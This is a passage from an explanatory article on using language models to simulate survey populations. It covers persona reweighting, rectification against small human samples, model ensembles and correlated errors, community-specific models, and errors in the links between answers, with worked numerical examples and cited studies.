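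The researchers used 100 personas and 1,000 example texts with Llama3-8B-Instruct to generate news articles and film and restaurant reviews. They measured how far the generated texts were from real ones with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares numerical summaries of the two sets. Averaged over four datasets, the distance was 59% lower than with the best competing method. These are the results for news articles:

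| Method | Distance from real articles |
|---|---|
| Learned mixture | 0.951 |
| Personas written without seeing the data | 1.674 |
| Random personas, most similar example text | 1.814 |
| Best competing method | 1.980 |
| Simple prompt | 3.535 |
| Learned mixture without example texts | 3.694 |

Learned weights roughly halved the distance compared with random personas. But without real human texts in the prompt, the mixture did slightly worse than a simple prompt with no personas, so most of its success depended on those texts. Bui and colleagues didn't test the mixture on survey answers.

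Reweighting personas is not enough to recover a population if the model is wrong about how each group answers. Suppose the model has 70% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates say yes. Every mixture of the two groups then gives between 60% and 70%, so no weights can reach a true figure of 46%. If the true figure were within that range, some weights would give the right total, but they might do so with the wrong share of graduates. Those weights would then give the wrong total on a question where the model's errors were different.

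### Weighting the training examples

Researchers can also apply weights during fine-tuning by multiplying the loss on each group's examples so that the groups count in proportion to their share of the population. The effect depends on whether the model can distinguish the groups.

Suppose a model trains on the 1,000 human answers from the first example, with prompts that don't mention education. Without weights, its loss is lowest when it answers yes 66% of the time. With weights of 0.44 and 6, its loss is lowest at 46%, which matches the population but neither graduates nor non-graduates.

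If the prompts do mention education and the model can learn each group's answers separately, the loss is lowest when it predicts 70% for graduates and 30% for non-graduates, whatever the weights. Weights then matter only when the model has to compromise between groups, for instance because it is small or training stops early. Large weights also push the model to fit chance variation among only 100 non-graduates. A group with no examples contributes nothing to the loss, however large its weight.

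### Differences that a census doesn't record

Even when every cell contains respondents, weighting assumes that the people in a cell who answered think like those who didn't. The earlier example of trust in the government broke this assumption, because people who trusted it answered more often. The problem can also come and go during a campaign. If some of a candidate's supporters stop answering polls after a bad debate, his share in the polls falls even though nobody has changed their mind.

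Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found this pattern in the Xbox data. When they adjusted for party as well as demographics, they found that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates, and little came from changes of opinion. Andrew Gelman, one of the Xbox researchers, reports strong evidence of the same bias in polls for the 2012 and 2016 elections.

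Adding party to the weights helped because party was closely related both to who responded and to how they planned to vote. But the government survey that pollsters often use for cell sizes doesn't record party, so Wang and colleagues relied on exit polls. For many questions, nobody has counted how many people have the trait that matters, such as distrust of strangers or willingness to discuss religion. Adding more census traits makes the people in each cell more alike, but it also creates more empty cells.

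A simulated population can match the census perfectly and still misrepresent the groups in it. If a model learned about rural women over 70 mainly from the few who write online, giving this group its correct share of the population treats those few as typical of the rest. Matching the census doesn't test that assumption, because the match would be just as close if the women who write online and those who don't had opposite views.

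In simulated surveys, Tigre and Souto tested a method that combines weights with a model of people's answers. When the chance of responding depended only on recorded traits, the bias stayed below 0.03 as long as either the weights or the answer model was correct. When the chance of responding depended on the answers themselves, the bias was about 0.23, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in at most 0.2% of runs.

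## What can a small sample of real people correct?

Rectification measures the model's error on a small sample of real people and uses it to correct the simulated estimate. This can help when the model is wrong about how a group answers, a problem that weights can't fix. Since 2023, researchers have mostly called this approach prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu link it to methods that survey statisticians developed in the 1970s.

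### How rectification works

A researcher starts with a large file, such as census data, that records people's backgrounds but not their opinions, and has the model answer a survey question for everyone in it. The researcher then asks a small random sample of the same population the same question, and has the model answer for them too. The sample's average simulated answer minus its average real answer measures the model's error. Subtracting that error from the simulated average for the whole file gives the corrected estimate.

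Most versions add a weight, λ, that sets how far the estimate relies on the model:

estimate = λF + (h − λf)

Here F is the simulated average for the whole file, h is the average human answer in the sample, and f is the simulated average for the people in the sample.

Suppose the model predicts that 60% of the people in the file would say yes. Among 100 real people, 45% say yes, but the model predicted 62% for them. With λ at 1, the estimate is 60 + (45 − 62) = 43%. With λ at 0.3, it is 18 + (45 − 18.6) = 44.4%. With λ at 0, the simulation has no effect and the estimate is the human average, 45%.

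The simulation's role is clearer when the formula is written as h + λ(F − f). The model predicts a slightly higher share of yes answers in the sample (62%) than in the whole file (60%), which suggests that the random draw included a few too many people inclined to say yes. The estimate therefore moves down from 45% by λ times 2 percentage points.

An error that shifts all the model's figures equally does not affect the estimate. If the model overstated every figure by another 20 points, F and f would be 80% and 82%, and the estimate would stay the same. Over many random samples, F and f are equal on average, so for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average, however biased the model is.

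### What the simulation adds

A human average from a random sample is also right on average, so the only reason to include the simulation is to make the estimate more precise. With N people in the file and n in the human sample, the variance of the estimate is

λ² × Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − λ × simulated) / n

The first term is close to zero when the file is large. The human average alone has a variance of Var(human)/n, so the simulation helps if subtracting λ times the simulated answers makes the human answers vary less.

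*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) gives the best λ as the covariance of the human and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated answers. This λ reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the human and simulated answers. If that correlation is 0.3 in the example and the file is very large, the best λ is about 0.3.

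| λ | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 5.0 points | 100 |
| 0.3 | 44.4% | 4.7 points | 110 |
| 1 | 43.0% | 5.8 points | 73 |

At best, the simulation improves the estimate as much as ten more interviews would. Relying on it fully is worse than ignoring it, because subtracting a prediction that is only weakly related to a person's answer mostly adds noise.

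The last column is the effective sample size, which equals n/(1 − ρ²) with the best λ. A correlation of 0.5 increases it by 33%, and one of 0.7 nearly doubles it. The gain depends on how well the model predicts which people are more likely to say yes, so a model with a badly wrong average can still be useful. A simulation that gives everyone the same answer adds nothing, even if that answer is the true average. Variance collapse therefore reduces the gain when it removes differences between people that the model could have predicted.

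### A test with 100 human answers

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested rectification on three questions from two American surveys. In one survey, about 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten the day before, and the target was their average energy intake, 1,766 kilocalories. The other two questions came from Pew's American Trends Panel. For one, 691 people compared their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and for the other, 643 people rated how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major decisions.

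The researchers simulated the answers in four ways. The first used prompts containing a person's demographic details, and the second added a persona that a language model had written from the person's earlier answers. The third used models fine-tuned on earlier rounds of the same survey, and the fourth used models fine-tuned on SubPOP, the collection of Pew questions and group answers. They used Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, but fine-tuned only the first three. They then drew 100 people as the human sample and treated everyone else's answers as unknown.

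The table shows averages over the three questions. Errors are percentages of the true average, and the last column shows the gain in effective sample size over using the human answers alone.

| Simulation method | Error, uncorrected | Error, λ = 1 | Error, tuned λ | Gain, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
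| Demographic prompt | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Persona prompt | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

The gains for SubPOP and demographic prompts are calculated from the results for each question because the paper's averages (1.3% and 4.0%) don't match those results.

The largest error came from the SubPOP models on the diet question, averaging 181%. Mistral's error of 360% corresponds to about 8,100 kilocalories a day. SubPOP contains multiple-choice questions about opinions, so training on it is poor preparation for simulating food diaries. Tuned rectification still reduced the average error on this question to 3.2%.

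Relying fully on the model (λ = 1) reduced effective sample size by 32 to 43% on average, so 100 human answers were equivalent to only 57 to 68. Tuning λ turned these losses into small gains. The largest average gain across the four models was 14%, for persona prompts on the diet question, where the gain for GPT-4o mini was 18%.

### The human answers do most of the work

Most of the reduction in error, from 35–86% to about 3–5%, came from the 100 people's answers rather than the simulation. Gains of 1 to 14% mean that the corrected estimates were about as precise as a plain average of 101 to 114 human answers. Even the 14% gain narrows the margin of error by only 6%. The plain average of the 100 answers would therefore have been almost as accurate, but the comparison of errors doesn't include it.

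Much of the remaining error is probably due to chance. For instance, if answers about living standards have a standard deviation of 1.3 steps, the average of 100 people's answers will typically differ from the true average of 3.16 by about 3%.

The chosen values of λ were also low, averaging about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. At 0.05, a 10-point difference between the model's predictions for the sample and for the population moves the estimate by half a point. A low λ can result from widely varying predictions as well as poor ones, but the gains in effective sample size also suggest weak correlations, roughly 0.35 at best and 0.1 at worst.

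The smallest gains may be due to chance, which can produce an apparent gain of about 1% when a researcher chooses λ to fit 100 answers and then calculates the precision from the same answers. Krsteski and colleagues cite work showing that tuning λ can reduce precision in small samples when the correlation is low. For two combinations of model and question, the simulated answers varied so little that the researchers couldn't calculate a valid correction.

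They repeated the test with a question about how much people would want to be paid to take part in a dangerous vaccine trial. Rectification reduced the error from 60–95% to 7–10%, but increased effective sample size by less than 2%. A baseline that used each person's earlier answer to the same question increased effective sample size by 584%, which they attribute to how consistently people repeat their answers. So predictions can be very valuable if they contain enough information about the individual.

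Tigre and Souto describe a mistake in their own work that shows how easily a correction can get undeserved credit. An earlier version of their method appeared to remove 83 to 99.5% of the error in simulated consumer and political surveys. They later found that the term meant to correct the model's answers cancelled out of the formula. The estimates had looked good because they depended mainly on the real sample's average.

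### Better predictors and larger surveys

Wei and Zhu tested rectification on 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey. For the large file, they used more than three million records from the American Community Survey, which covers traits such as age, education, occupation and income. They compared language models with conventional statistical models trained on real answers from earlier years or from other respondents in the same survey.

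| Predictor | Gain for health questions | Gain for opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical models, earlier years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical models, same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

These are average gains in effective sample size when estimating the population's average answer. A 7.5% gain on a survey of 3,544 people is equivalent to about 270 more interviews, which is useful when interviews are expensive. The best language model would add about 100. The formula fixes λ at 1, so tuning λ might have raised the language models' gains.

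Gains varied widely between questions. The biggest gains from the statistical models, about 34 to 36%, were for self-rated health, physical limitations and minutes of vigorous exercise. Gains were just over 20% for home ownership and support for legal marijuana, but small for many political and social attitudes, which demographics predict poorly. Gains were also usually smaller for estimates of how an answer varies with sex, age, education or race.

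Language models are more clearly useful when a question is new and nobody has answers to train on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of self-rated health correlated at 0.443 with people's answers. A statistical model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000. On this question, GPT-5-mini therefore did about as well as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 people, although demographics predict health much better than they predict most opinions.

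Accuracy on one question does little to predict accuracy on another, even for the same simulated people. Tigre and Souto examined simulations that GPT-4.1-mini had produced from more than 500 earlier answers per person. The correlation between human and simulated responses was 0.86 for whether people would buy a grocery product at a given price, but only about 0.39 for a probability puzzle that people often get wrong. Tigre and Souto suggest that the model reasons too logically to reproduce the mistake.

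### How to spend the human answers

Researchers can use human answers to train the model or to correct its estimates, but they shouldn't use the same answers for both. A fine-tuned model will usually fit its training answers better than new ones, so the error measured on its training answers would be too small.

Krsteski and colleagues tested how to divide 1,000 human answers to the diet question between fine-tuning and rectification. The error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning. It averaged 1.2% when fine-tuning received 20% or less, 1.9% at 40% and 3.0% at 60% or more. The corresponding gains in effective sample size were 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.2%.

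These gains are too small to justify the fine-tuning if the only aim is to estimate an average. Training on 200 answers leaves 800 for the correction, which would need a 25% gain to be as precise as a plain average of all 1,000. It is therefore probably chance that the low point is at 20% rather than at a smaller share. Krsteski and colleagues treat the percentages as rough guidance for these data. They recommend using all the answers for fine-tuning only when the aim is the best simulation for follow-up questions.

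*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found a larger benefit from asking more people the questions on which the model helps least. The study used 68 questions from a dataset of more than 2,000 people and their GPT-4o simulations, and 133 questions from an American election survey, simulated with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simulation was no use for about a third of all the questions, since the best λ was zero for 26 of the 68 and 40 of the 133. With equal numbers of people per question, tuned rectification cut the mean squared error by only 3.6% on the first set and 1.5% on the second.

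Their method sets the number of people for each question in proportion to the square root of the variance left after rectification. Suppose two questions matter equally, cost the same to ask, and have remaining variances of 0.25 and 0.09. The square roots are 0.5 and 0.3, so the method splits a budget of 800 answers into 500 and 300. The variances of the two resulting estimates then add up to 6% less than they would with an equal split.

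The remaining variance is unknown until people have answered, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted it from the wording of the question, using a model trained on past questions with both human and simulated answers. Together with rectification, this cut the error by 11.4% in the first dataset and 10.5% in the second, the same as having roughly a tenth more respondents. Statisticians have long known that asking more people the questions on which people differ most reduces error, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on a language model.

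### One correction for everyone can harm a group

A correction that is right for the population may be wrong for the groups in it. Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated diet answers by the same amount so that their average matched the corrected estimate, then measured the error for seven groups. These are the results for the model fine-tuned on the same survey:

| Group | Error before | Error after |
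|---|---|---|
| Men | 13.9% | 8.7% |
| Women | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Mexican American | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Household income $35,000–$44,999 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| Household income $100,000 and over | 8.3% | 5.5% |

The error fell for six groups but rose by more than half for women, who were the largest group and had the smallest error before the correction.

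A single shift can't fix errors that run in opposite directions. In an example from Tigre and Souto, the model Falcon-40B simulated voters' ratings of the Democratic Party on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with real voters' ratings, the simulated ones were 18.7 points too low for Democrats and 3.0 points too high for Republicans. Raising every rating would reduce the error for Democrats but increase it for Republicans.

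Measuring the error separately in each group avoids this problem, but it requires enough people from each group. A group that makes up 5% of the population will have about five members in a random sample of 100. For a yes-or-no question, the average of five answers has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points, and a weak simulation can't reduce that error by much. The researcher could interview more members of small groups, then weight each group by its share of the population.

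Emmenegger and colleagues show that correcting estimates by the model's average error on other groups or questions leaves them biased whenever the error differs across groups or questions. Their method uses the other data only to learn how to translate the model's predictions into likely human answers, and still measures the remaining error on people from the target group. They also prove that in large samples, learning to shift or rescale the predictions adds nothing beyond a well-chosen λ. The other data help only if the relation between predictions and answers is curved, for example if human ratings rise quickly at low predicted scores and then level off.

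### The simulated answers stay wrong

Rectification corrects a number calculated from the simulation but leaves the simulated people unchanged. In the first example, 600 out of every 1,000 simulated people say yes, but the corrected estimate is 430 with λ at 1. The calculation doesn't identify which 170 people should change their answer. A researcher could pick them at random to match that total, but might then change answers in the wrong groups.

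The same applies to every other quantity taken from the simulation. Correcting the average answer to one question doesn't correct the spread of answers or the results for other questions. To correct a whole response distribution, a researcher can treat each option as a separate yes-or-no question and use the same λ for all of them. The shares will then add up to 100%, but individual shares can be impossible. For example, if the model predicts that 2% of the whole file and 6% of the sample would choose an option, and 1% of the sample actually chose it, the estimate with λ at 1 is −3%.

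In the diet study, even the best simulation missed an individual's intake by an average of 815 kilocalories, almost half the average intake. Demographic details can't remove much of this error. Krsteski and colleagues show a group of white women aged 66 to 70, of similar weight and with no special diet, whose intakes ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories. So a corrected average doesn't justify trusting what any one simulated person would say in an interview.

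### The sample has to come from the people in question

The correction works only if the model's error in the sample represents its error in the population. In the graduate example, the model was right about graduates but wrong about non-graduates, so the weighted simulation gave 64% instead of the true 46%.

If the human sample contains only graduates, the real and simulated averages in the sample are both 70%. The measured error is zero, so the estimate with λ at 1 stays at 64%. With λ at 0, the estimate is 70%, which is further from the truth.

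When every group has some members in the sample but not in the right proportions, survey weights can solve the problem. Wei and Zhu tested this by treating the whole 2017 health survey as the population and repeatedly drawing a tenth of it. They used predictions from a statistical model trained on earlier years. The table shows the largest standardized bias for any of the health outcomes:

| Estimate | Largest bias |
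|---|---|
| Predictions with weighted correction | 0.006 |
| Weighted human answers alone | 0.009 |
| Predictions alone | 0.049 |
| Predictions with unweighted correction | 0.104 |

The unweighted correction did worse than no correction, because it applied an error measured on the wrong mix of people to everyone.

Weighting still can't correct the bias that arises when answers are missing because of what people would have said. Tigre and Souto found this in simulations and confirmed it with real data. They hid some voters' ratings of the two main American parties, then tried to estimate the average rating with the same method, which includes the language model's prediction among its inputs. When the chance that a rating was hidden depended only on recorded traits, the average error was at most 0.03 points on the 100-point scale. When it depended on the rating itself, the estimates were off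 by 5.3 to 5.7 points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average in at most 0.4% of trials.

The method also requires a list of everyone the researcher invited, showing who replied. A company that buys a ready-made panel of 200 customers usually doesn't know who declined to join, so it can't estimate how willingness to answer varies with age or income.

If researchers can't question anyone in a group, the formula has no measured error to subtract for that group. They could use the error measured on a similar group, but they would have to assume that the model is wrong by the same amount for both.

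## Do differently trained models cancel each other's errors?

Rectification requires answers from real people. If a researcher can't reach anyone in a group, one fallback is to average or pool the outputs of several models (an ensemble) and hope that their errors differ enough to cancel.

Researchers have tried three designs. The first and simplest averages the response distributions of several general-purpose models. The second has one model answer the whole questionnaire for each simulated person, so one respondent might come from Claude and the next from Gemini. For a single question, these two designs give the same distribution apart from chance, but only the second produces complete respondents. The third trains a separate model on each community's writing and combines the models, often weighting them by each community's share of the population. Unlike a mixture of personas within one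 model, this design can use text that a general model learned little from.

### What averaging removes

Suppose several models each estimate the share of people who would say yes to many different questions. All the models have the same average error, b, which is their shared bias. Each model's error also varies around b from question to question, with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two models' variations is ρ. If a researcher averages M of these models, the mean squared error is

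b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Only the last term shrinks as the researcher adds models.

With a shared bias of 10 points, a standard deviation of 6 and a correlation of 0.5, the three terms for one model are 100, 18 and 18. The typical error is the square root of their sum, 11.7 points. Averaging ten models reduces the last term to 1.8 and the typical error to 10.9 points. Averaging a thousand would still leave a typical error of 10.9 points. The table shows how much more averaging could reduce the error if the models' errors had less in common.

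| Shared bias | Correlation | Typical error, one model | Typical error, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.9 |

Averaging works very well in the last row, but simulated populations often have errors like those in the first. In the study of musical taste, all three models overstated the share of genres that people like. Their average was 20 points too high, compared with 16 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. If a researcher could measure the shared bias in the first row on a human sample and subtract it, a single model's typical error would fall to 6 points, lower than averaging any number of models could achieve.

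Averaging several models' response distributions protects against choosing a bad model. By the Wasserstein distance, the average is never further from the human distribution than the individual models are on average. The best model can be closer than the average, but a researcher without human answers doesn't know which model that is.

### Why pooling can widen the spread

Pooling answers from different models can reduce variance collapse. The variance of the pooled answers is the average variance within each model plus the variance between the models' averages. Even if each model always repeats a single answer, the pooled answers vary as long as the models' answers differ from one another.

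But this spread comes from differences between models, which may not resemble the differences between people. Suppose 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent of people choose answers 1 to 5 on a five-point scale. One model always answers 2 and another always answers 4. Pooled in equal numbers, their answers have a standard deviation of 1.0, close to the human figure of 1.1. Yet no simulated respondent gives the most common human answer, 3, and 60% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the human distribution.

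Averaging the answers themselves has the opposite effect. If the researcher gives each simulated person the average of the two models' answers, everyone answers 3 and the spread disappears. To keep that spread, the researcher has to average the distributions or draw simulated people from different models.

When simulated people drawn from different models answer a long questionnaire, all those from one model share its leanings on every question, so the simulated population may split into clusters that correspond to AI companies. Two opinions could then seem to go together only because the same model tends to give both.

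### A test of pooling with a word game

In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) tested whether a mixture of models could match the variety of real people. They used data from 106 native English speakers, who had one minute to say as many words beginning with F as they could. The speakers gave about 17 words each and 476 different words in total. Only 34 speakers said the most common word, "fun", and 201 of the words came from one person each.

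The researchers tested 34 models in 45 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. Each prompt stated a real participant's age, education and number of correct words. In 33 of the 45 configurations, the number of words was typically within 10% of the human average.

They then built mixed groups by randomly choosing one simulated answer from these 33 configurations for each of the 106 participants. Before drawing, they removed answers that were far too long or too short, which left 29 to 33 answers per participant. They repeated the draw 1,000 times. The table compares the number of different words in each group of 106 respondents. The figure for an average configuration is calculated from the 21 configurations for which Qiu and colleagues report individual results.

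| Respondents | Different words |
|---|---|
| Real people | 476 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 226 |
| Most varied of the 1,000 mixed groups | 214 |
| o3-mini alone | 193 |
| Average mixed group | 179 |
| Average single configuration | 117 |

Qiu and colleagues are clearly right to conclude that mixing failed to recover human variety, but it did help. The mixed groups used about 50% more words than an average configuration, and on average they were more varied than 19 of the 21 configurations. Mixing closed only about a sixth of the gap between an average configuration and people. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every simulated person would have worked better than any of the 1,000 mixtures.

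The models' vocabularies explain most of this. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of words that both used by the size of the smaller vocabulary. This overlap averaged 0.74 across all 21 configurations and 0.90 among Anthropic's. The models also mostly gave words that people gave. For example, at least one person gave 197 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 226 words. The simulated groups lacked the many words that only one or two people think of, and drawing from another model mostly repeated the common ones.

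An ensemble of each company's latest model may have less variety than one that includes older versions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave 110 different words, fewer than half as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 73, compared with 149 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among OpenAI's models, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo shared the least vocabulary with the others.

Listing words is very different from stating opinions, and the study covered one letter in one language. However, the study has an advantage over most survey tests because the answers are open-ended and rare ones are easy to count.

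### How alike are the models?

The word game suggests that models from different companies have a lot in common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in chatbots' answers to ordinary requests. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, then used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

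Some answers from different models shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that ensembles may not give real diversity if their members have similar training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that comparing answers to different requests exaggerates the effect. Two answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary even if their ideas differ. A metaphor comparing time to a river will score as quite similar to one comparing it to a thief. They found that pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the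 level the original study treated as a sign of convergence.

A smaller effect remained after this correction. Repeated answers from a single model scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas. Models also still concentrated on one idea in the original study's main example, a request for metaphors about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave this request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the answers used a river.

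Similar answers are a problem for an ensemble only when the models share the same mistake. The river may be popular with people too, in which case the models' agreement would be accurate. Neither study compares the models' answers with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human answers from online workers but didn't use them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

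*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study used published test results for 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found substantial agreement on both. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two.

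More accurate models had more correlated errors, especially when both models were accurate. Choosing the most accurate models for an ensemble can therefore reduce the benefit of combining them. In the table above, with no shared bias and a correlation of 0.5, combining ten models cuts the typical error from 6 points to 4.4. With a correlation of 0.8, it would cut the error only to 5.4.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. So even when nearly all the models in an ensemble agree, they may be wrong.

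These tests have one correct answer per question, so they don't measure errors in simulated opinions. A majority vote would also be the wrong way to simulate a population, because it removes minority answers. But a similar pattern appeared for opinions in the early Pew tests, where all nine models did poorly for some of the same groups. Averaging those models wouldn't have corrected any error they shared.

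### One model for each community

Training each member on a different community's writing could make the errors less alike. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), an early example of this design, fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news and social media. These community models write comments on a question, and a larger general model can then summarise them all, choose the one that best fits a particular group, or use them to produce a response distribution for a whole population.

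To simulate a population, the general model answers the question once for each comment, which gives a separate distribution d(i) for each community. The final distribution is

d = Σ w(i) × d(i)

where w(i) is the community's share of the population and the shares add up to 1. For American voters, the weights could be the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents.

The study tested the method on opinion surveys from many countries. The table gives Jensen–Shannon distances from the human answers for Llama-2-13B, used as a base model.

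| Country | Without community models | With community models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.283 | 0.217 |
| France | 0.327 | 0.257 |
| Japan | 0.361 | 0.283 |
| India | 0.296 | 0.254 |
| Argentina | 0.309 | 0.288 |
| Nigeria | 0.274 | 0.296 |

The community models helped most for the United States, where much of their training text came from. Averaged over base and post-trained versions of two general models, they reduced the distance by 25.8% for the United States and 9.3% for Nigeria. The weights are also hard to interpret outside the United States, because nobody can say what share of Nigerians a model trained on left-leaning American news represents.

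All six community models started from the same Mistral model, so they probably kept many of its errors. Their information also has to pass through the general model, which may leave it out. In a test of the summaries, the general models reflected only 51% of the community models' comments on average, and 34% of the summary sentences contained something that was not in any comment.

Jo criticises the method for assuming that each community model represents its community well, an assumption that is difficult to test. A model trained on right-leaning news, for example, has learned what journalists write for conservative readers. Many of those readers may disagree with what those journalists write, and the population weights can't correct this mismatch.

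### How fair was the test against survey training?

Suh and colleagues used Modular Pluralism as a baseline for the models they fine-tuned on SubPOP. On the OpinionQA questions, it mispredicted a group's most common answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a simple prompt. But its predicted distributions were farther from the human ones than a uniform guess was, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.285 versus 0.178. The same was true on the General Social Survey (0.279 versus 0.208).

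A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose people's answers split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across four ordered options. A model that always picks the first option gets the most common answer right, but its distance is 0.333, twice that of a uniform guess.

The comparison is a reasonable test of whether this method can predict the answers of a particular group, such as Republicans or Hindus. It is much weaker evidence about averaging community models, because it didn't average them. It used the version in which the general model chooses the comment that best fits the group and answers with that comment in the prompt. This suits a single group, but only one community model influenced each answer.

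The general model probably hurt the result too. The distributions came from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and its post-training probably narrowed them. Suh and colleagues found that, without community models or fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308 on the same questions and the base version scored 0.173. The poor distance may therefore come more from the general model than from the community models. A fairer test of pooling would use a base model with the population weights and compare the result with the same base model alone.

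The models fine-tuned on SubPOP also had the advantage of training on thousands of survey questions about the same 22 groups, whereas the community models had learned from political news and social media. The comparison was partly meant to measure the effect of that difference. The result is good evidence that survey answers are a better source than community writing for predicting how a surveyed group's opinions are distributed, but it doesn't help with groups that surveys miss.

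### Adding what the other models lack

*Modular Pluralism* includes a small test of whether adding a community model can fill a gap left by the existing ones. The researchers trained additional models, each on texts about the cultural norms of one continent. Adding the Asian model to the original six reduced the distance from survey answers by an average of 5.2% for Japan and India. Adding the African model reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. The distance for other countries stayed about the same.

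The new continental models worked best alongside the six older political ones. Replacing the political models raised Llama-2-13B's average distance over all countries from 0.299 to 0.319, but using both sets together reduced it to 0.277. This suggests that the two sets contributed different information. The gains were modest, perhaps because each new model had to cover a whole continent. Texts about a culture's norms also contain little information about how much its members disagree.

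A model with different information needs enough weight in the average to affect the result. Suppose nine general models overstate a group's support for a policy by 10 points, and a tenth model, trained on the group's own writing, gets it right. An equal average of all ten is still 9 points too high. To remove the error, the researcher would have to use the tenth model alone for that group. Without human answers, the only reason to trust it over the other nine would be a belief that the group's writers think like those who don't write.

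## What stays wrong after correction, and do larger models fix it?

Most of the methods so far correct one question at a time, which can leave the relationships between a person's answers wrong. Larger models, which companies are building anyway, might remove this error and others without any correction.

### The right answers from the wrong people

Suppose 100 people say whether they support a wind farm and a new railway. Half support each project, and most supporters of one also support the other. The table compares their answers with those from two simulations.

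| Supports | People | Simulation with no link | Simulation with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both projects | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Wind farm only | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Railway only | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Neither | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Total for the wind farm | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total for the railway | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both simulations match the people perfectly on each question alone. The error shows only if the same people answer both questions, so collecting more answers to each question separately wouldn't reveal it. A researcher who draws each answer separately from the correct percentages gets the simulation with no link between the answers.

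A negotiator looking for a coalition might propose building both projects so that nearly everyone gets something they want. In the simulation with the link reversed, 95 of the 100 people support at least one project. In the real population only 55 do, and the other 45 oppose both.

Simulated deliberation goes wrong in a similar way. When two real people in this example disagree about the wind farm, they agree about the railway only 18% of the time. In the simulation with no link between the two opinions, such pairs agree about the railway 50% of the time, so people who disagree in a simulated citizens' assembly would start with much more common ground than those in a real one.

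*Beyond Marginal Distributions* looked for such errors in 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. It simulated the groups with Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, first using a persona prompt and then using OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each fine-tuned on one group's Reddit posts. For each pair of questions with ordered answers, it measured how closely the groups' average answers rose and fell together, then compared the pattern over all pairs with the human pattern.

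For eight of the ten groups, OpinionGPT's answers to single questions were closer to the human answers than those from persona prompts. But it did worse than persona prompts at reproducing the human pattern of links, and both did badly. Its pattern had a correlation of 0.09 with the human one, compared with 0.16 for persona prompts and 0.999 for two halves of the human sample. When the study combined the questions into 12 topics, the correlations were −0.02 for OpinionGPT and 0.24 for persona prompts.

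These links are between the averages of ten overlapping groups, so they don't show whether one simulated person's answers are consistent with each other. The study couldn't test this because it generated each answer separately.

### Generating whole questionnaires

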